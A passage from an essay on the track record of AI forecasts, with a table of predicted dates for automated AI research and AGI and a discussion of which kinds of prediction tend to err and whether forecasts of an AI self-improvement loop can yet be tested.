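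| Wiblin | July 2026 | Fully automated AI research and development | Imaginable in 2027, plausible in 2028 |
| Kwa, at METR | February 2026 | 99% of AI research and development automated | About 2032 |
| Metaculus | By early 2026 | "Weak" and "strong" AGI, as set by lists of tests | About five years from 2025 |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |
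| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |

The Metaculus and survey figures come from Sarma and colleagues. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, estimates for AGI fell from about 50 years away to five. The site's stronger definition of AGI requires some skill with robots. The survey appeared in a journal in October 2025, but the researchers answered it in 2023, before the first reasoning models. Their median estimate for when machines would outperform people at every task had already moved 13 years closer in one year. Rewording the question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, so the survey is a weak guide to any exact date.

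No row gives a date for superintelligence in the strict sense, and only the AI Futures Project's second row comes close. The project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If governments or companies do slow it, 2027 could pass without a Superhuman AI Researcher and the forecast would be neither right nor wrong.

### Which kinds of claim people get wrong

The errors cluster by type. Forecasts of test scores have mostly been too low, above all in mathematics, though AI 2027's forecast of task lengths is a large exception. Forecasts of when AI would take over a job or spread through an industry have mostly been too high. Doing well on a benchmark takes one good model, while replacing a radiologist also requires handling rare cases, satisfying regulators and persuading a hospital. Revenue forecasts have erred in both directions, with Aschenbrenner's too high and AI 2027's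 apparently too low. This pattern comes largely from famous predictions, though, which people remember partly because they failed. Steinhardt's contest is better evidence because he fixed the questions in advance.

Automating AI research falls between a test and a deployment. The work is messier than a benchmark, but an AI company can use an unreliable agent on its own code without approval from a regulator or a customer. Amodei's forecast fits this, since it was months late at Anthropic, whereas Hinton's is years late. Sceptics who expect automated research to take as long as driverless cars and proponents who expect it to arrive as fast as Olympiad mathematics are probably both using the wrong comparison.

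There is no track record to consult for a sudden jump to superintelligence. I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. Until such a machine exists, every forecast of its arrival that comes due will be wrong, so past misses don't show that the next forecast will be wrong too. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

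A forecaster's good record on other questions is only weak evidence that their forecast of a sudden jump is right. AI 2027 says that its predictions up to the end of 2026 came largely from extending existing trends, and that its predictions for 2027, when AI's effect on its own development starts to dominate, are much less certain. Its fairly good record so far therefore shows skill at extending trends. The closest thing to a test of this feedback loop is the acceleration at Anthropic, which was greater than Kokotajlo expected, even though he believes in a strong loop. That is some evidence for the loop, but a first doubling of speed would happen whether the loop ran away or soon faded. The forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 will be one of the first about the loop itself that anyone can check, in about a year.
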